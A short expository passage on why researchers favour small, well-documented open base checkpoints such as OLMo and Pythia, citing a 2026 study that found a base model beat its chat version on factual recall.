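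No published study seems to have used TrueBase, perhaps because few academic groups can run a model of that size. Researchers have done much more with smaller checkpoints. The work on random rewards by Mao and colleagues, the search for character traits in OLMo 3 and the three-checkpoint crosscoders all relied on intermediate checkpoints of OLMo or Pythia models. A developer who wants researchers to use a clean baseline would probably do better to release one with 7 billion weights and full documentation than one with 398 billion and a short model card.

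When developers release no base model, researchers also can't measure how the chat version differs from it. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model completing text with its chat version answering through the chat interface. The base model scored 0.116 higher and did better on every type of fact in the test. For models with no released base version, the study could report only a single score, because there was "nothing to subtract".
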